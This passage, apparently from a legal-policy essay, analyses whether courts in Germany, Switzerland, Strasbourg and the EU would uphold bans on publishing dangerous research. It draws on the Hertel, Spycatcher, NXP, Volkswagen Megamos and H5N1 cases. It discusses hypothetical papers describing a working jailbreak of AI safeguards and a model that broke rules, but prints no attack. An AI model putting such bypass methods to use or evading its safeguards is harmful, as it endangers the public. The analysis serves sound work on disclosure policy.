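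A narrower law would have better prospects. It might cover only methods that make a model give substantial help with weapons capable of mass killing, expire after a fixed period or once the vulnerability is fixed, exempt what is already public, and give the author quick access to a judge. Würtenberger would probably accept such a law, since he himself suggests special review bodies and possibly a judge's approval for restrictions. Teetzmann's conditions would still be hard to meet, because the government would have to show a concrete danger to life and explain why the attackers couldn't find a bypass themselves.

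The Constitutional Court is unlikely to help authors in time. The Konstanz professors challenged a rule from December 2015, the regional administrative court referred their case in September 2017, and the decision came in March 2026. A 90-day ban would expire long before the court ruled, so the author would have to ask an ordinary court for urgent protection.

### The Swiss variant

Article 20 of the Swiss constitution also guarantees freedom of research, but the state has more ways to limit it. Under Article 36, a restriction must have a legal basis, serve a public interest or protect other people's rights, be proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. A serious restriction must be set out in a statute, unless there is a serious and immediate danger that the authorities cannot avert otherwise.

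Two of these rules make a ban easier than in Germany. The Swiss government can rely on any public interest, including foreign relations, and does not have to find a competing value in the constitution. In a real emergency, it can also act without a specific statute. A plan to publish a complete, practical attack on the cipher that protects Swiss bank transfers the next day might qualify as an emergency, but a general worry about what AI research may lead to would not.

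The Swiss constitution also prohibits censorship. The legal scholar Daniela Thurnherr, who examined the publication of sensitive research data in 2014, links this prohibition to the essence of the right but thinks the structure of the Swiss constitution still permits some weighing. On her view, prior review of a small class of dangerous papers might be lawful in Switzerland even if it would fail in Germany. Proportionality is therefore more important for a Swiss author, who may have no absolute rule to rely on.

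The hypothetical law on working bypasses would do no better at the last step of proportionality in Switzerland, where judges weigh much the same things. But Article 190 requires Swiss courts to apply federal statutes even if they violate the constitution. Human rights treaties can take priority over those statutes. In 1999, in a case about confiscated Kurdish propaganda, the Federal Supreme Court gave the European Convention priority over a federal statute that denied the owner access to a judge. A Swiss researcher prosecuted under a federal publication ban would therefore have to rely mainly on the Convention.

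## Test a restriction under the European Convention and the EU Charter

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects authors in Switzerland and the United Kingdom as well as in the European Union. The European Court of Human Rights has apparently never ruled on a ban on a dangerous scientific paper. Its closest judgments concern a retired scientist who attacked microwave ovens, newspapers that printed leaked secrets, and academics who criticized colleagues and judges. National courts have come closer in two cases where companies sued to stop papers about flaws in security chips, and they reached opposite results.

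### The Article 10 test

An injunction counts as interference by the state even if a private company asked for it. Article 10 therefore applies when an AI developer sues researchers over a jailbreak paper, although the developer has no duties under the Convention.

A restriction must have a basis in law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998) requires that law to be precise enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, the possible consequences of an act, though not with certainty. This requirement could decide a case about an informal request like the one the NSA reportedly made in 2026. If a European government pressed a laboratory so hard that the request amounted to an interference, and no law authorized the pressure, the government would lose before the court weighed the danger.

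The government rarely has trouble naming a legitimate aim, so the dispute is usually about necessity. The Court gives national authorities some latitude to judge necessity, called the margin of appreciation, but checks whether their reasons are relevant and sufficient and whether they assessed the facts acceptably. The margin is wide for national security and ordinary commercial disputes, and narrower when someone contributes to a public debate. Both sides in an AI case would therefore argue about how to describe the paper. If it presented an attack on a cipher, the government would treat it as a matter of national security, while the authors would call it a warning to everyone who uses the cipher.

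### Hertel and the microwave ovens

Hans Ulrich Hertel, who ran a private laboratory in retirement, and Bernard Blanc, a professor in Lausanne, analyzed the blood of eight volunteers before and after they ate food cooked in microwave ovens or prepared in other ways. Their 1991 paper reported changes that might correspond to the beginning of cancer. Hertel sent the paper to the *Journal Franz Weber*, an environmental quarterly with a circulation of about 120,000, which printed an extract in 1992. That issue's cover showed the Grim Reaper reaching for an oven. Blanc publicly dissociated himself from Hertel's interpretation.

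An association of appliance makers sued the journal's editor and Hertel under Swiss unfair competition law. It lost against the editor, partly because the judge thought an order would amount to "a kind of judicial censorship of scientific research". But in 1993 a court in Berne forbade Hertel, under threat of imprisonment, to state that microwaved food endangered health. Switzerland's highest court upheld the ban.

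The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by six votes to three. It accepted that the ban had a basis in law and protected the rights of others, but did not consider it necessary. Hertel had not chosen the cover or written the headlines, his own conclusions were cautious, and nobody had shown that sales had suffered. The ban nevertheless prevented him from stating the substance of his views. The court held that it did not matter that few scientists agreed with him, because in a field without certainty it would be unreasonable to protect only generally accepted ideas.

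A dissenting opinion (available on Lexploria) objected that Hertel's results did not stand up to scrutiny and that the Court should not replace a reasonable national assessment with its own. The Court has since moved some way towards this view and now gives considerable weight to how carefully national judges balanced the interests.

In 1999 the Swiss court narrowed the ban. It now only prohibited Hertel from telling the general public that the dangers were scientifically proved without mentioning that opinions differed, and from using symbols of death. In *Hertel v. Switzerland (dec.)* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights considered this a minor restriction and rejected his second complaint.

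For Manuscript C, the paper about a model that broke rules, these decisions suggest that a developer might win an order making the authors acknowledge a genuine scientific dispute about their conclusions, but would struggle to silence them. *Hertel* is less useful for Manuscript B, the working bypass, because the appliance makers feared that readers would believe a doubtful claim. A government that suppresses a bypass fears that readers will use accurate information, and a caveat would not stop them from doing so.

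### Secrets that are already out

In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the Court decided how Article 10 applies to prior restraints. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, had written a memoir, *Spycatcher*, that accused the service of unlawful conduct. The British government tried to stop the book in Australia, where Wright lived. When the *Observer* and the *Guardian* reported some of his allegations in June 1986, English judges ordered them not to publish more until a trial. The book came out in the United States in July 1987 and British travellers brought copies home, but the House of Lords, then the highest British court, kept the order in force.

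The Strasbourg judges declined to ban prior restraints altogether, but said that the dangers of such restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny", because even a short delay can deprive news of its value. They assessed the order separately for the periods before and after the Lords' ruling of 30 July 1987. By 14 votes to 10, they held that the order was lawful before the ruling, because publication could have damaged the government's claim before the trial. They held unanimously that it violated Article 10 after the ruling. The government could no longer keep the information secret, and its wish to protect MI5's reputation and discourage other memoirs was not a sufficient reason to continue the order.

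The Court applied similar reasoning in *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. Netherlands* (1995). In 1987 the staff of the Dutch weekly *Bluf!* obtained a report by the internal security service and planned to distribute it with the next issue. Police seized the copies, but the staff reprinted the issue overnight and sold about 2,500 copies. Dutch courts later ordered the issue withdrawn from circulation. The Court unanimously held that this was unnecessary because so many people had already read it. It also doubted whether the report had been sensitive enough to suppress, since it was already six years old, fairly general and marked only "Confidential", a low level of secrecy.

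This approach is more favorable to authors than the American hydrogen bomb ruling, in which Judge Warren refused to treat reports on a library shelf as public. The Strasbourg court asks whether people can actually get the information. Dated evidence of earlier publication therefore helps an author more there, and an author under a ban should return to court if the finding spreads.

This argument has two limits. The Court remarked in *Bluf!* that the state could still have prosecuted the people responsible, so wide circulation is a stronger argument against a ban than against a penalty. A government could also distinguish a leaked secret, which does most of its harm when an opponent first reads it, from a working attack, which can do more harm with each new user. If a bypass has appeared only on an obscure forum, publishing it in a well-known journal with instructions could make misuse more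 common. The Court has not had to address that distinction, and its answer would probably depend on evidence about how many attackers already use the method.

### Academic speech

In *Sorguç v. Turkey* (2009), a university lecturer gave out a conference paper criticizing how his university chose assistant professors. A colleague he had not named sued him and won damages. In *Mustafa Erdoğan and Others v. Turkey* (2014), a constitutional law professor published an article criticizing the judges who had dissolved a political party. The journal was not strictly academic. Three of the judges sued and won. The Strasbourg court found a violation in both cases.

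In *Sorguç*, the European Court of Human Rights described academic freedom as including the freedom "to distribute knowledge and truth without restriction". Lawyers for an AI researcher will want to quote that phrase, but they can't rely on it literally, because Article 10 itself permits restrictions. The Court set a more practical standard in *Mustafa Erdoğan*, where it said it would carefully examine any restriction on academics' freedom to do research and publish their findings. It extended this protection to opinions within a scholar's field of expertise, even controversial ones, and to publications for a general audience.

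Both cases were about criticism that offended somebody, and Manuscript C resembles them fairly closely if the developer feels insulted by the analysis. They provide much weaker support for a paper that gives strangers a working method of attack. They also suggest that an academic who posts results on a blog has the same protection as one who publishes in a journal, which matters in AI because much of the research appears first on company sites and preprint servers.

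### Access to state information

Researchers may also want information that the government holds, such as its evidence about a model. On 21 April 2026 the European Court of Human Rights decided how far Article 10 helps them get it. Two Dutch broadcasters, including the public broadcaster NOS, and a newspaper had asked for the government's records on the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. *Case of Nederlandse Omroep Stichting and Others v. the Netherlands* (2026) records that the minister identified 255 documents and, after a Dutch court had sent some of the decisions back, withheld 38 entirely, including all the minutes of the ministers' crisis committee. He relied on state security for only a few passages, which he said would reveal what the security services knew and how they worked.

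According to de Vries (2026), the Court found no violation in *Nederlandse Omroep Stichting and Others v. the Netherlands*. It accepted that the refusal to release documents interfered with the journalists' freedom of expression, because the documents were ready and available and the journalists needed them to report on a matter of great public interest. But it gave particular weight to the government's eventual release of much of the material, and it commended the Dutch courts for reading the withheld documents in full before ruling. It did not expect the state to explain itself in as much detail as usual on foreign affairs, and it held that a journalist's general interest in openness is not always enough to oblige a state to disclose.

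A government defending a publication ban would cite this judgment for its deference. That argument should carry little weight, since refusing to hand over the state's own papers interferes less with expression than forbidding people to publish their own results. The judgment is more useful as a guide to procedure. A ban is much more likely to survive in Strasbourg if a national judge has read both the uncensored manuscript and the government's secret evidence, and it is easier to attack if the judge accepted a ministry's summary. Authors should therefore ask the judge to read both.

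The Court is also slow. The journalists applied in April 2018 and waited eight years. An author who wants to publish this year has to win before a national judge, who must also apply the Convention.

### NXP v. Radboud University

In March 2008 a group led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University showed that the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip in the Dutch public transport card and London's Oyster card, had serious security flaws. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) reported that it immediately and confidentially told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP. The researchers withheld further details, sent NXP their paper in June and planned to present it in October. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the date. NXP refused and asked a court in Arnhem to ban the paper.

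NXP argued that the paper would help criminals break into its customers' systems, and that some customers would need years to replace their equipment. One of its executives told Tech Monitor that a chip, unlike software, cannot be patched immediately. The researchers replied that NXP had had enough time and that clones of the chip had been on sale since 2004, according to SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction*.

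On 18 July the judge refused the ban. Computable's *krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reported that the judge saw a great public interest in revealing the flaws, since people could then protect themselves. The judge also found that NXP had not convincingly shown that publication would create short-term security risks, and that its losses came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article. According to the university, the judge thought it had acted with due care.

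The argument about what caused the losses is weaker than it seems, because a bus company that bought the chips did not design them and could still lose money if thieves learned a method from the paper. The lack of evidence is a better reason, since NXP had known about the flaws for four months and, in the judge's view, still could not show what would go wrong in the near future.

### Volkswagen v. Garcia

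Five years later the same research group was in court again. Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege had found a weakness in Megamos Crypto, an algorithm used in car immobilizers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), the French company Thales created the algorithm and licensed it to the Swiss chipmaker EM Microelectronic. EM sold the chip to Delphi, which sold complete immobilizers to Volkswagen and other manufacturers.

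The researchers told EM in November 2012 and planned to publish nine months later. Volkswagen first heard of the paper on 23 May 2013. By then Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could sue in England. The company argued that the paper would help thieves steal millions of cars, and on 25 June Justice Colin Birss of the High Court granted an injunction until trial.

The English claim was for breach of confidence, so the source of the algorithm was crucial. The researchers had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a product for making car keys that anyone could buy for about €1,000. Birss thought that Tango's makers had probably misused Thales's trade secret and that the researchers ought to have realized this. Under section 12 of the UK's Human Rights Act, a judge may not normally stop publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win, and Birss thought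 Volkswagen or Thales probably would.

Birss then weighed the public interest, setting the high value of academic speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The order left the researchers free to say that an attack existed and that it exploited a weakness in the algorithm. Birss wrote that he would not have hesitated to refuse an injunction meant only to spare Volkswagen embarrassment, according to passages quoted in a reader comment on CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013). The researchers' refusal to cut one definition, as the chipmaker and Delphi had asked, counted against them. He called their appeal to responsible disclosure a self-justification.

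The recording industry had delayed Felten's own paper on music watermarks in 2001. In the same post, he said he thought Volkswagen did want to avoid embarrassment, whatever the judge's motives. He also doubted that readers would lose little from a cut that supposedly prevents a crime, because the main value of such a paper is its diagnosis of what went wrong.

The fullest critique is by Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, and the blog barnoldlaw (2013) reproduces long extracts. They explain that responsible disclosure means telling the manufacturer in confidence and setting a publication date at the outset, typically six weeks ahead for software and six months for hardware. The fixed date gives the company a reason to act. Birss's definition left out the date, so he considered the researchers obstinate when they were following a common practice and had waited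 longer than usual. Carolina and Paterson also note that others could lawfully obtain the algorithm by having a laboratory analyze the chip, which the court heard would cost about €50,000.

Their criticism of the reasoning about responsible disclosure is convincing. The judge's other main concern, the doubtful origin of the software, is harder to dismiss, although Carolina and Paterson found his evidence for it weak. Under *Bluf!*, the sale of Tango Programmer should have counted strongly against an order. But the buyers got a working program, and the paper would have shown them the algorithm inside it.

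The order was only provisional, but it outlasted the conference by two years. Verdult spoke there in August 2013 without describing the flaw. The conference organizers published the paper in a supplement in August 2015. King and Henderson (2015) wrote in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* that it was still relevant. According to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*, the authors had removed one sentence, which described a component of the chip's calculations. The published version still explained an attack that recovers a weak key in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. If removing one sentence was enough for Volkswagen, the court could have asked much earlier whether a smaller cut would do.

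### A jailbreak paper before the same judges

Neither ruling binds other courts, and both came from hurried proceedings. But they show which facts a judge is likely to look for if a developer tries to stop the publication of Manuscript B.

The two cases differ most obviously in where the researchers got their information. A bypass that researchers found by typing requests into their own accounts is their own work, and a developer would have trouble calling it a confidential secret. The developer would have a claim much like Thales's if they had worked from stolen weights or leaked details of the filters that screen requests.

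Advance notice helped in Arnhem but did little in London, where the company that sued had heard of the paper only a month earlier. Researchers who find a bypass that works on several models should therefore notify every developer, and preferably any large company they know has built a product on one of the models. The notice should state the publication date and explain why there is one, since Birss treated a fixed date as a sign of bad faith.

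NXP's argument about patching supports publishing most jailbreak papers, because a court has little reason to delay a paper for longer than the developer needs to block the prompt. A model with public weights is more like a chip in a travel card, because nobody can recall it. The Arnhem judge still allowed publication of the chip research, but only because NXP had not shown a short-term risk. A court could decide differently about a bypass that helps people make weapons.

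Authors can also prepare a version without the exact prompt and offer the prompt on request to scientists who want to check the result. A judge comparing that version with a total ban would find the ban hard to justify as necessary.

### When the EU Charter applies

Article 13 of the EU Charter protects scientific research. Under Article 51, the Charter always binds the EU's own institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. A German prosecution under a purely national secrecy law would normally fall outside it. The Charter would apply if a member state refused an export licence under the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, because the state would be implementing EU law. It would also apply to an order under the EU AI Act. A government can't avoid the Charter simply by invoking national security, because the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that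 this alone does not make EU law inapplicable.

Article 52 of the Charter allows a limit on a Charter right only if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. The limit must also genuinely serve an aim that the EU recognizes or protect other people's rights. A Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has at least the same meaning and scope, so the Strasbourg judgments also apply when interpreting it. The essence requirement could add to the Convention test, because a ban on all publication about bypassing AI safeguards might fail it without any weighing of benefits. A ban on publishing one prompt would still have to go through the proportionality test.

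The Charter's main advantage for authors is that, when it applies, any national judge must set aside a conflicting national statute without waiting for a constitutional court or the European Court of Human Rights. The Convention doesn't have this effect by itself. In the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, judges can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention but must still apply it. An author in an EU country should therefore look for a link to EU law before relying on the Convention alone.

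### Commission v. Hungary

The leading judgment on Article 13 concerned the Central European University, an American-accredited university in Budapest. A 2017 Hungarian law allowed foreign universities to operate in the country only if they also taught in their home state and that state had signed a treaty with Hungary. The university taught only in Budapest, and it moved its degree courses to Vienna. The European Commission sued Hungary over the law.

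In *Commission v. Hungary* (C-66/18, 2020), the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary. The Charter applied because the law interfered with freedom of establishment and the free movement of services, and breached world trade commitments that form part of EU law. Hungary said it was protecting public order and preventing fraud, but it gave no specific evidence of a serious threat. The Court adopted the Strasbourg court's description of academic freedom, including the freedom to disseminate information, and added that the right protects the institutions in which academics work.

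A university could use this ruling if a government threatened its licence over AI research, and the ruling's requirement for specific evidence would also help individual authors. But the case was about where and how a university may operate, and the judges did not have to decide when a state may stop a paper from being published.

The Court of Justice has come closest to that question in *Funke Medien* (2019), where the German government tried to use copyright to make a newspaper group take leaked military reports on Afghanistan off its website. The Court refused to create a general press exception to copyright, but told national judges to interpret the existing exceptions in the light of the Charter. It also doubted whether such factual reports were original enough for copyright. The newspaper won in the German courts the following year. Copyright would be an equally poor way to suppress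 a jailbreak paper that quotes a model's answers.

A government would prefer to cite *RT France v. Council* (2022), in which the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld a broadcasting ban on a channel controlled by the Russian state. The judges emphasized that the ban was temporary and left the channel free to do research and interviews. The ruling supports short restrictions over long ones, but it offers little guidance on restricting independent scientists because it concerned a wartime ban on a foreign state's broadcaster.

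### EU legislation on freedom of research

No EU statute yet spells out what Article 13 requires. The Bonn Declaration, which ministers from EU countries signed in 2020, includes the right to publish results but is not binding. In January 2024 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on the freedom of scientific research. The Commission promised in 2025 to include that freedom in a European Research Area Act, which it planned to propose in 2026.

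Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on such an act before an author can rely on it. Its value to AI researchers would depend mostly on its exceptions. If it let each government restrict publication for reasons of national security without showing evidence, it would protect researchers less than Strasbourg's case law already does.

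## What happened when governments restricted dual-use biology

In the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, governments tried to control what two groups of scientists could publish, whereas companies had brought the lawsuits over travel cards and car keys. Both groups' papers still appeared in full by June 2012. The dispute led to a Dutch court case that ended without settling whether a scientist needs an export licence to publish. It also pushed the United States towards overseeing research mainly by withholding funding.

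### Two viruses that spread between ferrets

The H5N1 bird flu virus had seldom infected people, but about 60 percent of those it infected died. Edith Schippers, the Dutch health minister, gave that figure in a letter to parliament, printed in the lower house's file *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Tweede Kamer, 2012). Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from birds. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to find out whether H5N1 could change so that it spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both groups used ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

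Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, where he said someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. His team had combined genetic engineering with repeated infection of ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that as few as five mutations could let the virus travel through the air between the animals. Kawaoka's paper suggested that four mutations in one surface protein might be enough, though CIDRAP News stressed its many qualifiers, including that his virus was a hybrid with most of its genes from the 2009 pandemic flu.

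Neither experiment showed that the virus would spread between people. In the published papers, no ferret that caught either virus through the air died. Fouchier's remarks in Malta had given a more alarming impression.

### The advice to cut the methods

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Schippers noted that the board had never advised cutting a manuscript before. The board feared that someone could build a virus deadlier than the Spanish flu of 1918, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Fouchier and Kawaoka accepted the cuts under protest.

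The board wanted some researchers to have the methods, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give the full details to those who were authorized. But someone had to decide who qualified, including in countries where H5N1 was circulating and laboratories clearly needed the information. Sending the withheld details abroad might also have required an American export licence.

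In January 2012, flu researchers declared a 60-day halt to this kind of experiment, which they later extended to about a year. In February, the World Health Organization gathered flu experts in Geneva, who concluded that publishing the full research after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing part of it.

On 30 March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both teams had supplied more data and explained their results more clearly. The board concluded that the papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the research, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in wild viruses. It also worried that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu.

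The new data seem to have mattered a good deal, which suggests the board gave its first advice on too little evidence. But six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper after seeing the new data, so the reversal didn't settle how dangerous the paper was. No court considered the advice. The board could only make recommendations, and the journals and authors followed them, so nobody had an order to challenge. The two laboratories depended on NIH money, so they might have found it difficult to refuse.

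### A licence to post a manuscript

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but had no law for that purpose, according to Arms Control Law. They turned to the EU's 2009 regulation on dual-use exports, which requires a licence to send listed goods or technology out of the EU. The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them. The government considered e-mailing the manuscript to *Science* in Washington an export.

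Fouchier at first refused to apply, although he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied under protest. On 23 April 2012 Dutch officials discussed the research with foreign scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague. Four days later Henk Bleker, the deputy minister responsible for trade, granted the licence, as Medical Xpress's *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012) reported. *Science* published the paper on 22 June.

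Kawaoka's paper, which reported a similar result, had already come out in May. He had sent it from Wisconsin to a British journal, and the American rules did not require a licence.

The Dutch government had improvised. That September, ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they had no policy or detailed rules for dual-use research at any stage from grant application to publication. The environmental permit for Fouchier's experiments had covered only safety, and nobody had considered whether he should publish.

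### How the Dutch court read the exemptions

The EU regulation exempts two kinds of information from its controls on technology. One is "basic scientific research", which it defines as work to gain new knowledge that is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The other is information "in the public domain", which is already available without restrictions on passing it on.

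Erasmus relied on both exemptions when it sued. Fouchier argued that he had wanted to understand how H5N1 becomes transmissible between mammals, and that his methods were well known. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP News, the judges held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. They said courts should interpret the exemptions strictly, and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

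The last point is sound, since an export control would achieve little if exporters could exempt themselves. The reasoning about a practical goal is much weaker. Every experimenter tries to make something happen, so on this reading almost any successful experiment would have a practical goal. The definition depends on the work's main purpose, and a scientist can make a virus airborne mainly to learn how it becomes airborne. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, recalled in an interview with Arms Control Law that Fouchier sometimes described the project as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

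The public-domain exemption was always going to be hard for Fouchier to use, because a new result isn't public before its first publication, even if it was produced with known techniques. A European author of a new finding therefore has to rely mostly on the exemption for basic research, which the Haarlem court narrowed. American rules avoid this problem by also excluding drafts that authors submit for publication.

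Fouchier warned that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would now need permits across the EU. He also pointed out that the ruling didn't apply to his planned work on H7N9, a strain that had killed 43 people that year, because H7N9 was not on the list.

### Annulled without an answer

Erasmus appealed, and on 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling, but only on procedural grounds. Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from the case, which meant the Haarlem court should never have heard it. The appeal judges did not decide whether the work was basic research, or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper.

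The government nevertheless told a biological weapons treaty meeting that August that the litigation had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen thought that most people still considered a licence necessary, and that an author who objected should go to court before asking for one. That advice is legally sensible, but the case had taken more than three years from licence to final ruling, and few scientists would delay a paper that long. A government that grants every licence may therefore never have to defend the requirement.

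Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means in every member state, and the Dutch case never reached it. In a new case, researchers could also cite the Charter's protection of research as a reason to interpret the control narrowly, rather than the exemptions. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions.

The EU's control list also includes some technology for breaking encryption, so a cryptographer in Amsterdam who e-mails an attack found by an AI model to an American conference could be told to apply for an export licence, as Fouchier was. Breaking a cipher in use seems at least as much "a practical goal" as making a virus airborne. The list doesn't include technology for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary jailbreak paper.

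The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had advised the government to adopt a better procedure, in which researchers could consult a new, permanent, independent commission at any point in a project. In October 2014 the government refused, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted the decision, and van der Bruggen objected that both offices belong to the government.

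### American oversight through funding

The White House issued its first general policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, the day before the board reversed itself. The policy covered federally funded research on 15 pathogens and toxins. If the risk was too great, an agency could classify the research or stop funding it (Aftergood, 2012, *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*). A 2014 policy required universities to review such work themselves.

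In October 2014 the government turned from publication to the experiments themselves and stopped new funding for studies that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced that pause with review by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, critics complained that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

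The Biden administration combined these rules in a 2024 policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months.

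The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Federal agencies may no longer pay for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project only has the potential to become dangerous, an independent federal body reviews it first and should normally finish within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy covers research on any biological agent, rather than a fixed list of pathogens, if the research could have one of seven outcomes and cause "significant negative societal consequences".

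Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy's definition of negative consequences includes an "information hazard", so an agency could refuse to fund a project partly because of what readers might do with the published results.

The passage on publishing is mild by comparison. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research, the authors must describe their precautions. Editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says on its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* page that the policy isn't meant to impede publication. Grant recipients face more pressure than journals because they may have to accept a plan that includes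 warning journals before submission and managing how they share information. If an official used such a plan to block a paper, the researchers could cite *Stanford v. Sullivan*, in which a judge struck down a vague publication clause in an NIH contract.

None of these policies lets an official ban an unclassified paper by a scientist who takes no federal money. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, the government needs further legislation to stop everyone in the United States from doing dangerous gain-of-function research. But a university that takes any federal life sciences money must now report such research each year, even when private donors pay for it.

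By late 2026 the new system was only partly in place. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, calculates that the deadline was 18 October for creating the review body and 17 November for agencies' guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps projects that the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous paused until the guidance and the review body exist, so delays in setting up the system can stop research as effectively as a refusal would.

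The policy lets scientists use computers to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once scientists plan to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor the dangers of AI.

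Controls on funding are easier to defend in court than publication bans, and they take effect before anyone has a dangerous result to publish. They also deter some research, but it is hard to measure how much because nobody counts the experiments that scientists decide not to propose. Van der Bruggen had heard of American researchers who no longer started projects on pathogens such as anthrax because of the hurdles.

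### Germany's advisory commissions

Germany chose to advise researchers and let them decide, an approach the Dutch government rejected. After the bird flu dispute, the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, set up a joint committee on security-relevant research. It encourages universities and research institutes to create local ethics commissions, which scientists can consult about a project or a paper.

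The joint committee's fifth activity report (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert 2024, in *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Sicherheitsinteressen in Zeiten geopolitischer Polarisierung*) counts at least 122 such commissions or similar bodies, serving more than 300 institutions. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the commissions reported at least 124 cases. They rejected the proposal entirely in nine, about 7 percent.

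That comes to roughly one case per commission in eight years. The committee concludes that research of serious concern is a rare exception in universities, but the figures are also consistent with scientists failing to recognize a problem or preferring not to ask. The committee acknowledges that many commissions are not firmly established, that researchers may not know about them or accept them, and that commissions can lose expertise. A low rejection rate doesn't show that the advice is useless, since a commission may improve a project without rejecting it.

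The German system is easier to extend to AI than the American one because it isn't limited to biology. Under the committee's 2022 recommendations, summarized in Ordnung der Wissenschaft (2023), the test is whether someone could directly misuse a result to cause considerable harm, and the examples include autonomous robots and surveillance technology. A German university group with a dangerous AI finding can therefore already ask a commission for advice, though one made up mostly of biologists and lawyers might not be able to tell whether a jailbreak still works.

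### How far the comparison reaches AI

American biology policy depends on the government paying for much of the research. The bird flu studies also needed expensive high-containment laboratories, which officials could inspect. The largest AI companies pay for their own research, and someone looking for a jailbreak may need only a laptop and an account. Funding rules like those for biology would not have controlled the Fable 5 jailbreak or the cryptographic findings of 2026, all of which came from companies. Such rules could still cover academic groups with federal grants.

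Research on the capabilities of the most advanced models looks more like virology, because only a few companies can do it first. About 40 flu researchers paused their own field for a year, so a voluntary agreement among those companies is conceivable. But the companies compete much more fiercely than flu scientists do, and their agreement would not stop laboratories in other countries.

Unlike a virologist's methods, a working AI prompt can be used without a laboratory or training, so withholding it may prevent more misuse. But a leak also undoes the restriction more completely, because anyone can copy the prompt and use it.

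Jailbreak research moves too fast for the review timetable used in biology. Fouchier had applied for his grant four or five years before the Malta conference, which gave officials plenty of time to ask questions. A researcher can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, and a developer may fix it before a 90-day review is over. Officials would learn little from reviewing a jailbreak project at the funding stage, since neither they nor the researchers could know yet which safeguards would fail. Even in biology, the experts' view of the risk changed within four months.

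The bird flu case provides little evidence about whether withholding methods works, because both papers appeared in full before anyone had tried it for long. Nobody has publicly linked either paper to an attack since, which is mildly reassuring but may only reflect how hard the experiments are to repeat. Publishing an easily copied AI method would be a much harder test of whether full publication is safe.

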